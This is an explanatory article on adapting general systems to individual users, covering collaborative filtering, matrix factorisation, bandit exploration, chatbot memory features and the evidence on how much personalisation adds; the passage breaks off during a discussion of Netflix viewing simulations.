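# Adapting general systems to individual users: what research on recommenders and interactive machine learning shows, and how far it applies to language models with memory

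## What does it mean to adapt a general system to one person?

Personalisation means changing a system's output for one person on the basis of information about that person. Film and music services, online shops, news feeds and search engines do it, and since about 2024 the large chatbots have too. Companies usually build one system for everybody and then fit it to each user, because one person supplies far too little data to build a system from. Researchers in recommender systems, interactive machine learning and human-computer interaction have studied how to do this for about three decades. Most of their experiments concern systems that choose from a catalogue or sort things into classes, so it is less clear how far the results apply to chatbots, which write free text.

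### One person and three systems

Suppose Ana subscribes to a film service, trains a photo classifier to sort her pictures, and talks to a chatbot with memory.

The film service has a catalogue and a record of what all its subscribers watched and how they rated it. Its software finds patterns in that record, for instance that people who finish one Danish crime series often start another, and it uses the same patterns for every subscriber. To fill Ana's home screen, the service combines these patterns with her own viewing history and any ratings she gave.

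The photo classifier starts with no categories, and Ana has to supply them. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes an early program of this kind, Crayons, which let a designer teach a computer to pick out, say, hands in a camera image. For each pixel, Crayons computes about 175 features from the colours in and around it, and the set of features is the same for every designer. The designer paints a few pixels as skin and a few as background. The program then builds a classifier, which is a rule that assigns each pixel to a class, and shows the result over the whole image so that the designer can paint over the mistakes. In the paper's example, the first attempt labelled too much of the hand as background, the second labelled some of the background as skin, and a third round of painting produced a working skin classifier. The classifier for any one task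 uses between three and fifteen of the features, and which ones it uses depends on what the designer painted.

The chatbot runs on a language model that all its users share. It stores notes about Ana: her job, her dog's name, and that she doesn't eat meat. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, compares answers to the same question with and without such notes. A diver asks what to buy to use TTL, a form of automatic flash exposure, with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist of flashes, triggers and cables, and the diver still has to work out which ones fit together. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and two models of flash, recommends one trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes. OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature, so it shows what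 memory is for but is weak evidence of how often it works.

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting how a text continues. Its makers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well. Its context is the text it reads before each reply: the user's message, the conversation so far, and anything the company adds. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the parameters. Memory is information about a user that the chatbot stores and uses in later conversations. In current products, software generally adds stored notes or passages from old chats to the context. When Ana's chatbot suggests lentils and her neighbour's suggests roast chicken, the same model with the same parameters has written both replies, after reading different text.

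### The shared part and the individual part

The shared part of a system is the same for all its users, usually because the system learned it from their pooled data. The individual part is what the system holds about one user. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes a system that combined the two and set the pattern for recommenders. It helped readers find worthwhile articles on Usenet, a worldwide bulletin board that then had more than 8,000 discussion groups. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. Rating servers compared each reader's past ratings with everyone else's, and predicted a score for an unread article by giving more weight to the ratings of people who had agreed with that reader before. Predicting one person's choices from those of many others is called collaborative filtering.

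In the paper's worked example, Meg rated an article high and Lee rated it low. Ken has tended to agree with Meg and disagree with Lee, so his predicted score is high. Nan has partly agreed with Lee, so her predicted score is lower, at 3.75. Both predictions use the same ratings of the article, and they differ only because Ken and Nan have different rating histories.

Resnick and colleagues contrast this with a system by David Maltz that combined all ratings of an article into a single score for everyone. Such a score draws on other people's judgement and may well be useful, but it isn't personalised. This difference matters when someone reports that personalisation helped, because a list of popular items also helps people and takes less computation.

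The user representation is whatever stands for the individual inside the system. In a film service it may be a history of actions, or a short list of numbers computed from a large table of ratings by a method called matrix factorisation. In Crayons it is a set of painted pixels and the resulting classifier. In a chatbot it is mostly ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page for the chatbot Claude, describes a settings screen that lists everything in the memory by topic and lets the user read, change or delete each entry. Ana could correct a wrong sentence about herself there, but she could do little about a wrong number in the film service's list.

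The three systems also differ in whom Ana's data affect. In a recommender, her ratings enter the pool and change the predictions for strangers, just as their ratings change hers. Her paint in Crayons affects her own classifier, and her chatbot's notes affect her own conversations. However, a company may separately train later models on what users write, which would change the shared part for everyone.

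### Feedback, loops and changing tastes

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a star rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as clicks or viewing time, from which the system infers a judgement. GroupLens collected both from the beginning. Its software recorded how many seconds a reader spent on an article, although the rating servers did not yet use this figure. In the sample message that Resnick and colleagues print, a reader identified as Pseudo1 gives one article a 1 after twelve seconds and another a 2 after seven. Two ratings are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a reader can spend longer on an article and still rate it lower.

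Rating things takes effort, and even a little effort matters. An earlier version of the software, which seven people tried at a Schlumberger research laboratory, made readers open a menu and a window to recommend an article. This took only seconds but was clearly slower than moving on to the next article, so the designers replaced it with a single keystroke or click. Companies came to rely on behaviour partly because it requires no extra effort from the user. The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback is less clear with a chatbot. Ana can press a thumbs-down button, which is explicit, or rephrase her question, which is implicit, but she can also write a sentence about what she likes.

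Engagement is how much people use a system, measured in clicks, plays, replies or time spent. A company can treat it both as implicit feedback for the system to learn from and as a measure of whether the system succeeds, but neither practice shows that people are better off.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output shapes the behaviour from which the system then learns. Resnick and colleagues pointed out in 1994 that if the first few readers of an article rate it too low, the score may never be corrected, because the people who would have liked the article may not open it. An article rated too highly will attract more readers, who will correct its score. Feedback loops also bias comparisons between systems. Readers who follow server X's predictions rate mainly the articles that X favoured, so their ratings are not a fair test of a rival server Y. For their next trial, the researchers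 therefore asked each participant to read and rate every article in a fixed set.

Collaborative filtering also assumes that people's tastes stay the same, at least for a while. Resnick and colleagues thought that preferences for most kinds of articles were probably "fairly stable over time". Preference drift is any change in a person's preferences over time, and induced preference shift is the part that the system causes. Suppose Ana watches fewer thrillers and more documentaries than she did a year ago. She may have changed jobs or made new friends, or the service may have put documentaries at the top of her screen every evening until she acquired the taste. Her viewing history looks the same in each case. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to know what Ana would have watched under a different system, and nobody can observe that directly for one person.

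An out-of-date memory is a simpler fault. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that keeps recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user has flown home. The chatbot's notes about the user's location are out of date, though the user's tastes may not have changed.

### Three traditions and their questions

The standard problem in recommender research is choosing which items from a long list to show a user in limited screen space. Researchers usually measure success by how well the system predicts a rating or choice that they have held back from it.

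Interactive machine learning is the study of how a person can teach a model. Knox's course slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, give two conditions. The person must see the result of the learning and respond with input that affects further learning, and must do so intentionally, as a teacher. Ana meets both when she corrects her photo classifier, but she doesn't meet the second when she watches a film, even if the service learns from it, because she isn't trying to teach it.

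This kind of teaching changes what makes a learning method good. Ordinary machine learning aims for excellent predictions on new data from limited examples, and it matters little if training takes days. Fails and Olsen argued that speed matters more when a person can see and fix errors at once. They wanted a new classifier within one to three seconds of each round of painting, so they rejected neural networks, which trained too slowly, and chose decision trees, which classify by a series of simple yes-or-no tests. A companion paper, *Interactive machine learning* (2003), presented the cycle of training, viewing and correcting as a general model and contrasted it with classical machine learning.

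Researchers in human-computer interaction study when adaptation helps the person using a system, since even a correct prediction can get in the way. They distinguish adaptive interfaces, which change themselves, from adaptable ones, which the user changes. GroupLens's designers had to consider early on how to make predictions helpful, because three news-reading programs displayed the same predictions in different ways. One kept the articles in their usual order and added a column of scores. Another moved the discussions with the highest predicted scores to the top. The third showed bars instead of numbers. In a pilot test of the first two programs, participants mostly preferred the arrangement they were used to, and several found it hard to pick out high scores in a column of numbers. The designers then replaced the numbers with letter grades.

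### From GroupLens to chatbots with memory

Before GroupLens, a system named Tapestry let people filter documents by other people's evaluations, but readers had to decide for themselves whose evaluations to follow. GroupLens, which Paul Resnick and John Riedl began in 1992, calculated this for them. Miller, Riedl and Konstan later reported a larger test, a seven-week trial with 250 users and more than 20,000 articles. In 1996, members of the group founded a company to sell the technique, and by 2006 the film service Netflix was offering a $1 million prize for better predictions.

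Chatbots went through a similar development much faster. ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, mostly saved what a user told it to save. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws notes from past conversations without being asked. In January 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced that users of Google's chatbot in the United States could connect it to their Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search accounts. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* traces the idea back to the use of people's history and preferences in web search.

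Memory then spread beyond paying customers. Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March 2026 and made it easier to import chat history from a rival chatbot, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced its improved system on 4 June. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve it to free users by a factor of about five. Claude's memory is now on by default for individual accounts, though Anthropic leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in.

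Within about a year, ChatGPT went from storing mainly what people asked it to store to gathering notes from anything they wrote. Recommenders had earlier made a similar shift from ratings to behaviour, and their hardest problems arose in using behavioural data.

### What a result has to specify

The common claim that personalisation works can mean very different things, depending on what the researchers measured, on whom, for how long, and against what comparison.

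In the first GroupLens pilot at the University of Minnesota, four people said that the predicted scores eventually matched their interests fairly closely. The predictions were not much use at first because the system lacked data about new users and items, a problem researchers now call the cold start. Nobody compared the four with readers who had no predictions or who saw only an average score. Resnick and colleagues acknowledged this, and said that even their next, larger test was not meant to show that people preferred filtered news. The trial by Miller and colleagues provides much better evidence in terms of sample size and duration, with 250 users over seven weeks, but even a large trial needs a comparison to show a gain.

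OpenAI evaluated its new memory system by testing whether ChatGPT recalls facts about a user, follows stated preferences and accounts for the passage of time. It compared the results with those of its own 2024 and 2025 memory systems. The tests use prompts written for the purpose, such as a vegetarian's request for meal ideas, which the model passes if the dishes contain no meat. This is a reasonable way to check the software, but the tests involve no real users and each covers only one reply.

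## How does a recommender predict one person's choices from everyone's behaviour?

Suppose the film service keeps its ratings in a table, with a row for each subscriber, a column for each film, and a number wherever a subscriber has rated a film. Almost all of the table will be empty. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Salakhutdinov and Mnih, 2007) reports that the ratings Netflix released for its prize contest came from 480,189 customers and covered 17,770 films. The roughly 100 million ratings fill only about 1.2% of the cells in such a table. A recommender estimates the missing numbers in Ana's row and shows her the films with the highest estimates. Since Ana has rated few films, most of the information has to come from other people's rows.

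### Neighbourhood methods

GroupLens's servers measured how similar two readers' tastes were by computing the correlation between their ratings of the articles both had rated. The correlation runs from −1, for readers whose ratings move in opposite directions, to +1, for readers whose ratings rise and fall together. To predict a reader's rating of a new article, the server started with that reader's average rating. It then added a weighted average of how far other readers' ratings of the article were above or below their own averages, using the correlations as weights.

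Suppose Ana gives films 3 stars on average. Ben, whose ratings have a correlation of +1 with hers, rated a film two stars above his own average. Carla, whose ratings have a correlation of −0.5 with Ana's, rated it one star below her own average. Because Carla tends to disagree with Ana, her low rating counts slightly in the film's favour. Ana's predicted rating is 3 + (1 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1)) / (1 + 0.5), or about 4.7 stars.

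Measuring ratings from each person's own average accounts for differences in how people use the scale. Resnick and colleagues describe two readers who agree perfectly, except that one uses only the scores 3 to 5 and the other only 1 to 3. A 5 from the first reader then becomes a predicted 3 for the second. Even the ratings of someone who mistakenly thought 1 was the best score would be useful, because they would correlate negatively with other people's.

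The method assumes that people who agreed in the past will continue to agree. Resnick and colleagues knew of some contrary evidence from a study of five people, whose preferences for newswire articles had very small correlations. But five people may be too few to include a well-matched pair. Two people may also agree about technical articles and disagree about jokes, so GroupLens kept a separate table for each discussion group.

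Correlation is unreliable when two people have rated few of the same films. If they have only two films in common, their correlation is always +1 or −1, unless one of them gave both films the same rating. *Similarity functions for user-user collaborative filtering*, a later post from the GroupLens research group, instead recommends the cosine of the angle between two people's lists of ratings after subtracting each person's average. This measure predicted better than correlation in tests on stored data.

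Comparing people with people also becomes slow. A large shop would have to search through tens of millions of customers while one of them waits for a page to load. In addition, many pairs of customers have no purchases in common, because even an active customer may have bought well under 1% of a catalogue of two million books. *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, 2001) therefore compares items instead. In one version of the method, two films are similar if the people who rated both tended to rate both above, or both below, their own average rating. These similarities change slowly, so the shop can compute them in advance.

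To predict Ana's rating of a film, the item-based method averages her own ratings of similar films, weighted by how similar each one is. If the film has a similarity of 0.8 to one that she gave 5 stars and 0.2 to one that she gave 2 stars, the prediction is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2, or 4.4 stars. (If the weights didn't add up to 1, we would divide by their sum.) Other people's ratings determine which films count as similar. Sarwar and colleagues found that this method was much faster than comparing users and somewhat more accurate.

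### Matrix factorisation

A neighbourhood method cannot directly compare two people who have rated no films in common, even if both love Danish crime series. Matrix factorisation avoids this problem by describing every person and film on the same small set of scales. Koren, Bell and Volinsky suggest 20 to 100 scales in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). A film's list of numbers, its vector, records how strongly the film has the quality each scale measures, and a user's vector records how much the user likes each quality. To predict a rating, the system calculates the dot product of the two vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

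Much of the variation in ratings has little to do with individual taste, and the system accounts for this part separately. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is usually rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe is a critical viewer who usually rates films 0.3 stars below average. The first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars. The dot product only has to predict how his rating will differ from this estimate.

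Nobody decides in advance what the scales mean. When Koren and colleagues plotted the first two scales computed from the Netflix data, one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads. The other ran from mainstream, formulaic films to quirky independent ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were next to each other on these two scales, but a third scale separated them.

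The system finds the vectors by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible. If r is a rating after subtracting the averages, p is the user's vector and q is the film's, the loss is:

Σ (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ (Σ ‖pᵤ‖² + Σ ‖qᵢ‖²)

The first sum adds up the squared prediction errors over the ratings people have given. The rest penalises large numbers in the vectors, and adding this penalty is called regularisation. Without it, a model with 50 scales could fit a user's three ratings perfectly in countless ways, most of which would predict a fourth rating badly. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and engineers usually choose it by testing several values on ratings they have held back.

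Finding all the vectors at once is hard because the best user vectors depend on the film vectors, and vice versa. But with the film vectors fixed, an exact formula gives each user's best vector. One common procedure therefore solves for the users, then for the films, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Another goes through the ratings one at a time and moves that user's and that film's vectors slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

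The penalty also determines what happens to a new user. Suppose other subscribers' ratings have already given two films the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ana joins and rates the first film one point above average and the second one point below. If her vector is (a, b), then the predictions for the two films are simply a and b. With a penalty of 1, the system looks for the values that minimise:

(1 − a)² + (−1 − b)² + a² + b²

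The terms in a are smallest at a = 0.5, and the terms in b at b = −0.5, so Ana's vector is (0.5, −0.5). For a third film at (0.8, 0.2), the system predicts that Ana will rate it 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3 points above average. Without the penalty, her vector would have been (1, −1) and the prediction 0.6. The penalty halves the prediction because two ratings are weak evidence.

If Ana has rated nothing, only a² + b² remains, which is smallest when both numbers are zero. Every prediction then equals the film's average, which the service knows from other people's ratings. As she rates more films, her own ratings count for more and other people's count for less. If she rated ten films at (1, 0), each one point above its average, her first number would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

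This depends on adding the penalty once per user, as Salakhutdinov and Mnih do. Koren and colleagues put it inside the sum over ratings, so it is added again for each rating. With the same λ of 1, Ana's first two ratings would then give (1/3, −1/3). If she rated only films at (1, 0), her first number would stay at 0.5 however many she rated.

Salakhutdinov and Mnih tested the effect of the penalty on the Netflix data using root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake in stars. A model with no penalty reached an error of 0.9258, then got worse as training continued because it had started to fit chance patterns in the data. A model with a strong penalty never got below 0.9430. Adjusting the penalties automatically during training lowered the error to 0.9197. These differences look tiny, and a later section considers how much they matter to users.

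### Cold start

In the Netflix data, predictions for new users did fall back to the average. For users with fewer than five ratings, the standard model of Salakhutdinov and Mnih was almost exactly as accurate as a program that gave every film its average rating, so these users got hardly any personalisation. This was often hidden in published results because researchers commonly removed people with few ratings before testing.

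The most direct remedy for a lack of ratings from a new user is to ask for some. Some film sites have new members rate a set of films when they register, but people give up if the questionnaire is long. A service can also use behaviour, such as searches and purchases, or facts such as age and postcode. Koren and colleagues show how to include these in matrix factorisation by giving each action or attribute its own vector, learned from all users' data, and adding it to the user's own vector. Someone who has rated nothing then starts from a position typical of people with the same attributes, which may be wrong for that person.

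Services can recommend new items by using descriptions of their content. The internet radio service Pandora employed trained analysts to score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, so it could recommend a song that nobody had yet played. Such descriptions are expensive to produce and miss qualities that are hard to put into words. Once enough ratings exist, collaborative filtering is generally more accurate.

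A more sophisticated remedy is to learn a good starting point for each new user from earlier users. Salakhutdinov and Mnih did this by using the fact that people choose which films to rate. They extended their model to give each film a second vector, which describes what having rated that film suggests about a person. A user's starting point is the average of these vectors for the films they have rated, and the model then adjusts it to fit the ratings they gave. This improved predictions considerably for people with few ratings but made little difference for people with many.

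They also tested the model on 50,000 additional users, giving it only the list of films each had rated and none of their scores. Even so, it did slightly better than predicting each film's average score, with an error of 1.0510 compared with 1.0726, or about 2% lower.

Suppose people who rated the same two films as Ana tend to like films that are high on the first scale, so the system learns (0.4, 0) as their starting point. The penalty now applies to the distance from this point instead of from zero. Before the system sees Ana's scores, it predicts that she will rate the third film 0.32 points above average. After it sees them, her vector becomes (0.7, −0.5) and the prediction rises to 0.46.

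Meta-learning trains a recommender to adapt to new users by treating existing users as if they were new. The training program fits the model to a few of one user's ratings, checks its predictions against the rest of that user's ratings, and adjusts the model's starting point so that the next quick fit will work better. After many thousands of these rounds, a few ratings from a new user should be enough for useful predictions. This can work only if new users resemble those used in training.

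### Trying uncertain items in order to learn

The unfairly low early ratings that worried Resnick and colleagues are a problem for all of these methods, because a service that always shows the item with the highest estimate may never correct an estimate that is too low for another item. It therefore has to divide its recommendations between exploitation (showing what seems best) and exploration (showing something uncertain to find out how good it is).

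Statisticians call choosing among options with unknown payouts a bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm also has information about the person and the items before each choice. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used one to pick articles for Yahoo's front page, where stories changed constantly and many visitors had no history. For each visit, the algorithm receives features describing the reader and the available articles. It shows one article, records 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and updates its estimates. It doesn't learn how the reader would have responded to the other articles.

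A simple approach, called epsilon-greedy, shows a random article on a small fraction of visits and the best-looking article on the rest. Li and colleagues proposed a more selective method, LinUCB. It gives each available article a score and shows the article with the highest one:

score = x · θₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

x is the list of features and θₐ is a vector of weights for article a, so the first term is the estimated chance of a click. The system finds θₐ with the same kind of penalised fit as for Ana's film ratings, but it fits one vector per article, using many readers' clicks. The second term measures uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ records which kinds of readers have already seen the article, and the term is large when few of them resembled the current reader. The constant α sets how much the system explores.

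If the only feature equals 1 for every reader, Aₐ is the number of times the system has shown the article, plus one, and θₐ is the number of clicks divided by Aₐ. Suppose article A has had 10 clicks in 99 showings, article B has had none in 3, and α is 0.5. A's score is 0.10 + 0.5 × √(1/100), or 0.15. B's score is 0 + 0.5 × √(1/4), or 0.25, so the system shows B. If B gets no clicks in its next eight showings, its score falls to 0.144 and the system goes back to A. With more features, the same process applies separately to different kinds of readers, so an article the system has shown often to sports fans may still be worth trying on someone who reads about finance.

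Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on more than 33 million events recorded while the Yahoo page was choosing articles at random. It got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored readers' features, and its advantage was larger when data were scarcer. So the features helped most where collaborative filtering is weakest, though the test measured only clicks.

Companies often use cruder methods than this. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che and McInerney, 2025), a paper from Columbia and Netflix, reports that many production systems show random items to a share of their users, some only for an initial period after an item's release. These methods work with any prediction model, and they suit systems that update once a day instead of after every click. In computer experiments with short periods and such batched updates, random exploration at a well-chosen rate could do better than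 Thompson sampling, a more sophisticated method that picks each item with the probability that it is the best one.

In recent reports, engineers in industry also favour simple rules. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes how Pinterest gives new content a chance to be seen. Pinterest's engineers compared a formula based on how often people had already seen an item with a bandit built on a neural network, and in some cases chose the formula because it was simpler and easier to interpret. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes an online shop that uses a contextual bandit to choose and order seven groups of recommendations on a page, rather than individual items.

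Exploration takes longer when the outcome is slow to appear. A podcast service that judges recommendations by listening over 60 days would have to wait two months to learn whether a new show was a good one to recommend. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method that updates its estimates from early listening. In a randomised test, it recommended recently released shows no more often than before, but each recommendation of these shows led to much more listening on average. The method had apparently shifted recommendations towards the shows that kept their listeners.

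### Sequence models

Matrix factorisation stores a vector for every user and has to recompute it when the user does something new. At 100 numbers per vector, two million subscribers would require 200 million numbers, while 7,000 titles would require only 700,000. A sequence model stores vectors for the titles but not for the users, and computes a user's vector from their history when needed.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model of this kind for about two million Netflix users and 7,000 titles to estimate how much recommendations add to viewing. Their model is simpler than many commercial ones. It first looks up the vectors of the titles a person has watched, in order. A small neural network transforms each vector and gives it an attention weight, which sets how much it counts at that moment. The model rescales the weights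 to add up to 1 and computes the weighted sum of the transformed vectors. A second small network turns this sum into the person's current preference vector.

The rest of the calculation resembles matrix factorisation. The model takes the dot product of the preference vector with each title's vector, adds a bonus if Netflix is currently recommending the title on the home screen, and converts the totals into probabilities for each option, including watching nothing that day. During training, the model can use only what a person watched before the day it is predicting.

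Leaving aside the two networks, the central step is a weighted sum of the vectors of the films a user has watched. If Ana has watched the films at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, her vector is (0.7, 0.3). The weights come from parameters that all users share, and the list of films is the only part specific to her. Her vector therefore changes after she watches another film, without any retraining, and a new subscriber has a vector after watching one title. The number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of users.

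Ana rated the second film below average, but the model in this example counts it only as something she watched. Zielnicki and colleagues record a title as watched once someone has spent a set number of minutes on it, and this record can't show that the person disliked it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) had already pointed out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that behavioural data contain little evidence about what people dislike. The networks may learn that some viewing patterns predict a switch to a different kind of title, but they have to infer this from what people watch next.

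The model learned sensible relationships between titles from viewing alone. It placed the dating show *Love Is Blind* close to *Married at First Sight*, and *Despicable Me 4* close to *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and far from the adult drama *A Man in Full*. But a new title still has no vector, so the cold-start problem remains for items. Zielnicki and colleagues address this in a second version, which builds the vectors from the titles' characteristics and from labels that people assigned to them.

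*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading methods in commercial recommenders moved from item-based filtering to matrix factorisation, then to deep neural networks, and recently to sequence and foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that a company trains once on very broad data and then uses for many tasks. In a recommender, the data are mostly histories of what people watched, clicked or bought, and other parts of the system can use the vectors the model produces. Netflix engineers described such a model in 2025.

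A newer model can be added without replacing the rest of a recommender. Netflix's system in 2025 still worked in stages, with one algorithm choosing and ordering the rows of the home page and others ordering the titles within each row. Aridor and colleagues also argue that recommenders tend to recommend popular titles when they have only weak evidence of a user's interest in less popular ones, and that better models do this less. Ana's example showed the same move toward the average in a much simpler system.

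Some recent recommenders generate recommendations much as a language model generates text. Each item has a short code, usually computed from its content, so that similar items have codes that start the same way. Two Danish crime series might have the codes 12-7-3 and 12-7-9. The model reads the codes of the items in a person's history and produces the code of the next item one part at a time. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, began using such a system, OneRec, in 2025. Since a new video's code comes from its content, the model can use what it has learned about videos with similar codes to recommend the new one before anyone has watched it.

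Like a chatbot with memory, a recommender of this kind uses the same parameters for everyone, and only its input is specific to the user. However, it can recommend only existing items, so the software has to discard any code that belongs to no item. The service can also show each item to other people and learn from their responses, whereas no one but Ana may ever read a chatbot's reply to her.

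## How much does personalisation add, and how is that measured?

If the film service recommends a crime series to Ana and she watches it, the recommendation may have led her to something she would have missed, or she may have been about to search for it anyway. To find out what personalisation adds, researchers have to estimate what people would have watched under another system, such as a list of popular titles. They mainly use held-out tests, live experiments and structural models, which measure different things.

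A held-out test, or offline test, checks a system's predictions against recorded user choices that the researcher withheld from it. A common score, the hit rate, is the share of withheld items that appear among the system's top five or ten suggestions. These tests are inexpensive, and anyone with the data can repeat them. However, the system scores a hit for suggesting a film the user would have found anyway, and scores nothing for suggesting one the user would have loved but never came across.

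In a live experiment, researchers assign people to different systems at random and compare what they do. This measures the effect on behaviour, but only for the systems the company ran and the period it ran them. A structural model is a set of equations describing how people choose. Researchers fit it to existing data and use it to simulate systems that nobody has tried on users, so the accuracy of the results depends on the model's assumptions.

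### Held-out accuracy and weak comparisons

By the late 2010s, neural networks dominated research on recommendation algorithms, and their designers regularly reported better scores than earlier methods had achieved. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked 18 neural methods presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 and could reproduce the results of only seven. They then compared these seven with carefully tuned simple methods, such as the neighbourhood methods of the 1990s and 2000s. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The remaining neural method beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

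One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks, a neural network. Its designers reported that it beat every rival on three datasets, but they did not say how they had tuned the rivals. On data from CiteULike, a site for saving research papers, a tuned method that compares users had a hit rate of 82.1% for the top five suggestions, against 80.7% for the neural network. On data from the review site Epinions, the neural network beat the other personalised methods with a hit rate of 42.0%, but a list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, reached 54.3%. The original paper did not include such a list, so its readers could have mistaken a tendency to suggest popular items for successful personalisation.

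The critique concerned progress in algorithms and gives no reason to think personalisation is useless. Most of the simple methods that did well were personalised, and on the CiteULike data the popularity list had a hit rate of only 18.0%. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the comparison in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

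RecSys, a leading conference in the field, opened a track for reproducibility studies in 2020. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed the track's first six years. They concluded that it had improved transparency and documentation, but that researchers still relied on the same few datasets, chiefly from MovieLens, Amazon and LastFM. Of the 50 papers they analysed, 11 split the data into training and test sets at random, and 29 did not report how they split it. A random split can let a system use what a user watched in June to predict what they watched in May, which may inflate its score.

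Researchers have also continued to compare new recommenders with weak rivals. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found poorly tuned rivals in research on recommenders that try to infer a user's current intent. According to *Eval4DiRec* (2026), Benigni and colleagues could fully reproduce only a minority of results for recommenders based on diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators. Well-tuned simpler methods often did better than the diffusion-based ones.

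### Personalised and popular podcasts on Spotify

For two weeks in April and May 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten podcasts to 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries. None of them had ever played or followed a podcast on Spotify. For about half, a neural network chose the podcasts using their music listening and demographic information. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that the personalised row increased average podcast streams per user by 28.9%.

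All of this gain came from getting more people to try podcasts. The number of users who played at least one podcast rose by 36.3%, while people who would have listened under either system played slightly fewer. This was probably partly because Spotify removed the row once someone had played or followed a podcast. The 28.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to what personalisation adds for established listeners.

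Holtz and colleagues also measured how varied each person's listening was using Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of it falls in one category, such as comedy, and about 0.69 if it is split equally between two. Among people who played any podcasts, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group, meaning that each person's listening was narrower on average. Because the personalised row had drawn in extra listeners who may have differed from the rest, the researchers also estimated the effect for people who would have listened either way. The reduction was almost the same, at 11.3%. A measure of how much listeners differed from one another rose by 6.0%.

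The opposite can also happen. If four people each listen to a different show, and a recommender then leads all of them to shows A and B, each person hears more variety but the group as a whole hears less. Holtz and colleagues note that Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found a pattern like this in another field experiment, where individual diversity stayed the same or rose while overall diversity fell. The two teams studied different algorithms and measured diversity differently, so neither result holds for recommenders in general.

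### What a recommendation adds for a single film

Everyone in the Spotify experiment saw recommendations, so it couldn't measure how much recommending a particular item raises the chance that someone chooses it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that predicts how its users will rate films but doesn't stream them.

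For each of 1,006 users, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with similar predictions. In each group, they randomly chose one film as a control, one that could appear in a survey, and one that could be both surveyed and recommended. The survey showed the film's title and poster, and asked how much the user expected to like it and how certain they were. This drew attention to the film without suggesting that the site predicted the user would like it.

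The clearest results come from groups in which the site had asked about or recommended at least one film. Over six months, users reported watching 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey-only films and 3.2% of the films available for recommendation. A looser measure, based on when users rated films, gave 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. On either measure, drawing attention to a film accounted for less than half of the increase between the control films and those available for recommendation.

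The rest seems to come partly from information. When users had been very uncertain about a film, recommendations changed how certain they were and brought their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. On average, they did neither. Recommendations also raised the chance that users looked up a film on its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while the survey alone had no effect. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude in a revised version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, that information matters more than attention, particularly for less experienced users.

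The participants were volunteers who had each rated more than 100 films, so they may have trusted the site's predictions more than most people would. Because each user had films in all three conditions, the comparison can't show whether people watched more films overall or just watched the recommended ones instead of others.

### Simulating other recommenders at Netflix

A company is unlikely to show millions of subscribers random titles for months to measure how much less they watch, so Zielnicki and colleagues simulated this with their model of Netflix viewing. To separate a title's appeal to a person from the effect of Netflix recommending it, they had to assume that once they accounted for everything the recommender knew about users and titles, the remaining differences in what it showed people were effectively random. Netflix's deliberate exploration makes this assumption more plausible.

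They defined engagement as the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. They also measured how concentrated viewing was by squaring each title's share of viewing and adding the squares. The sum is 1 if everyone watches the same title and 0.01 if 100 titles have equal shares.

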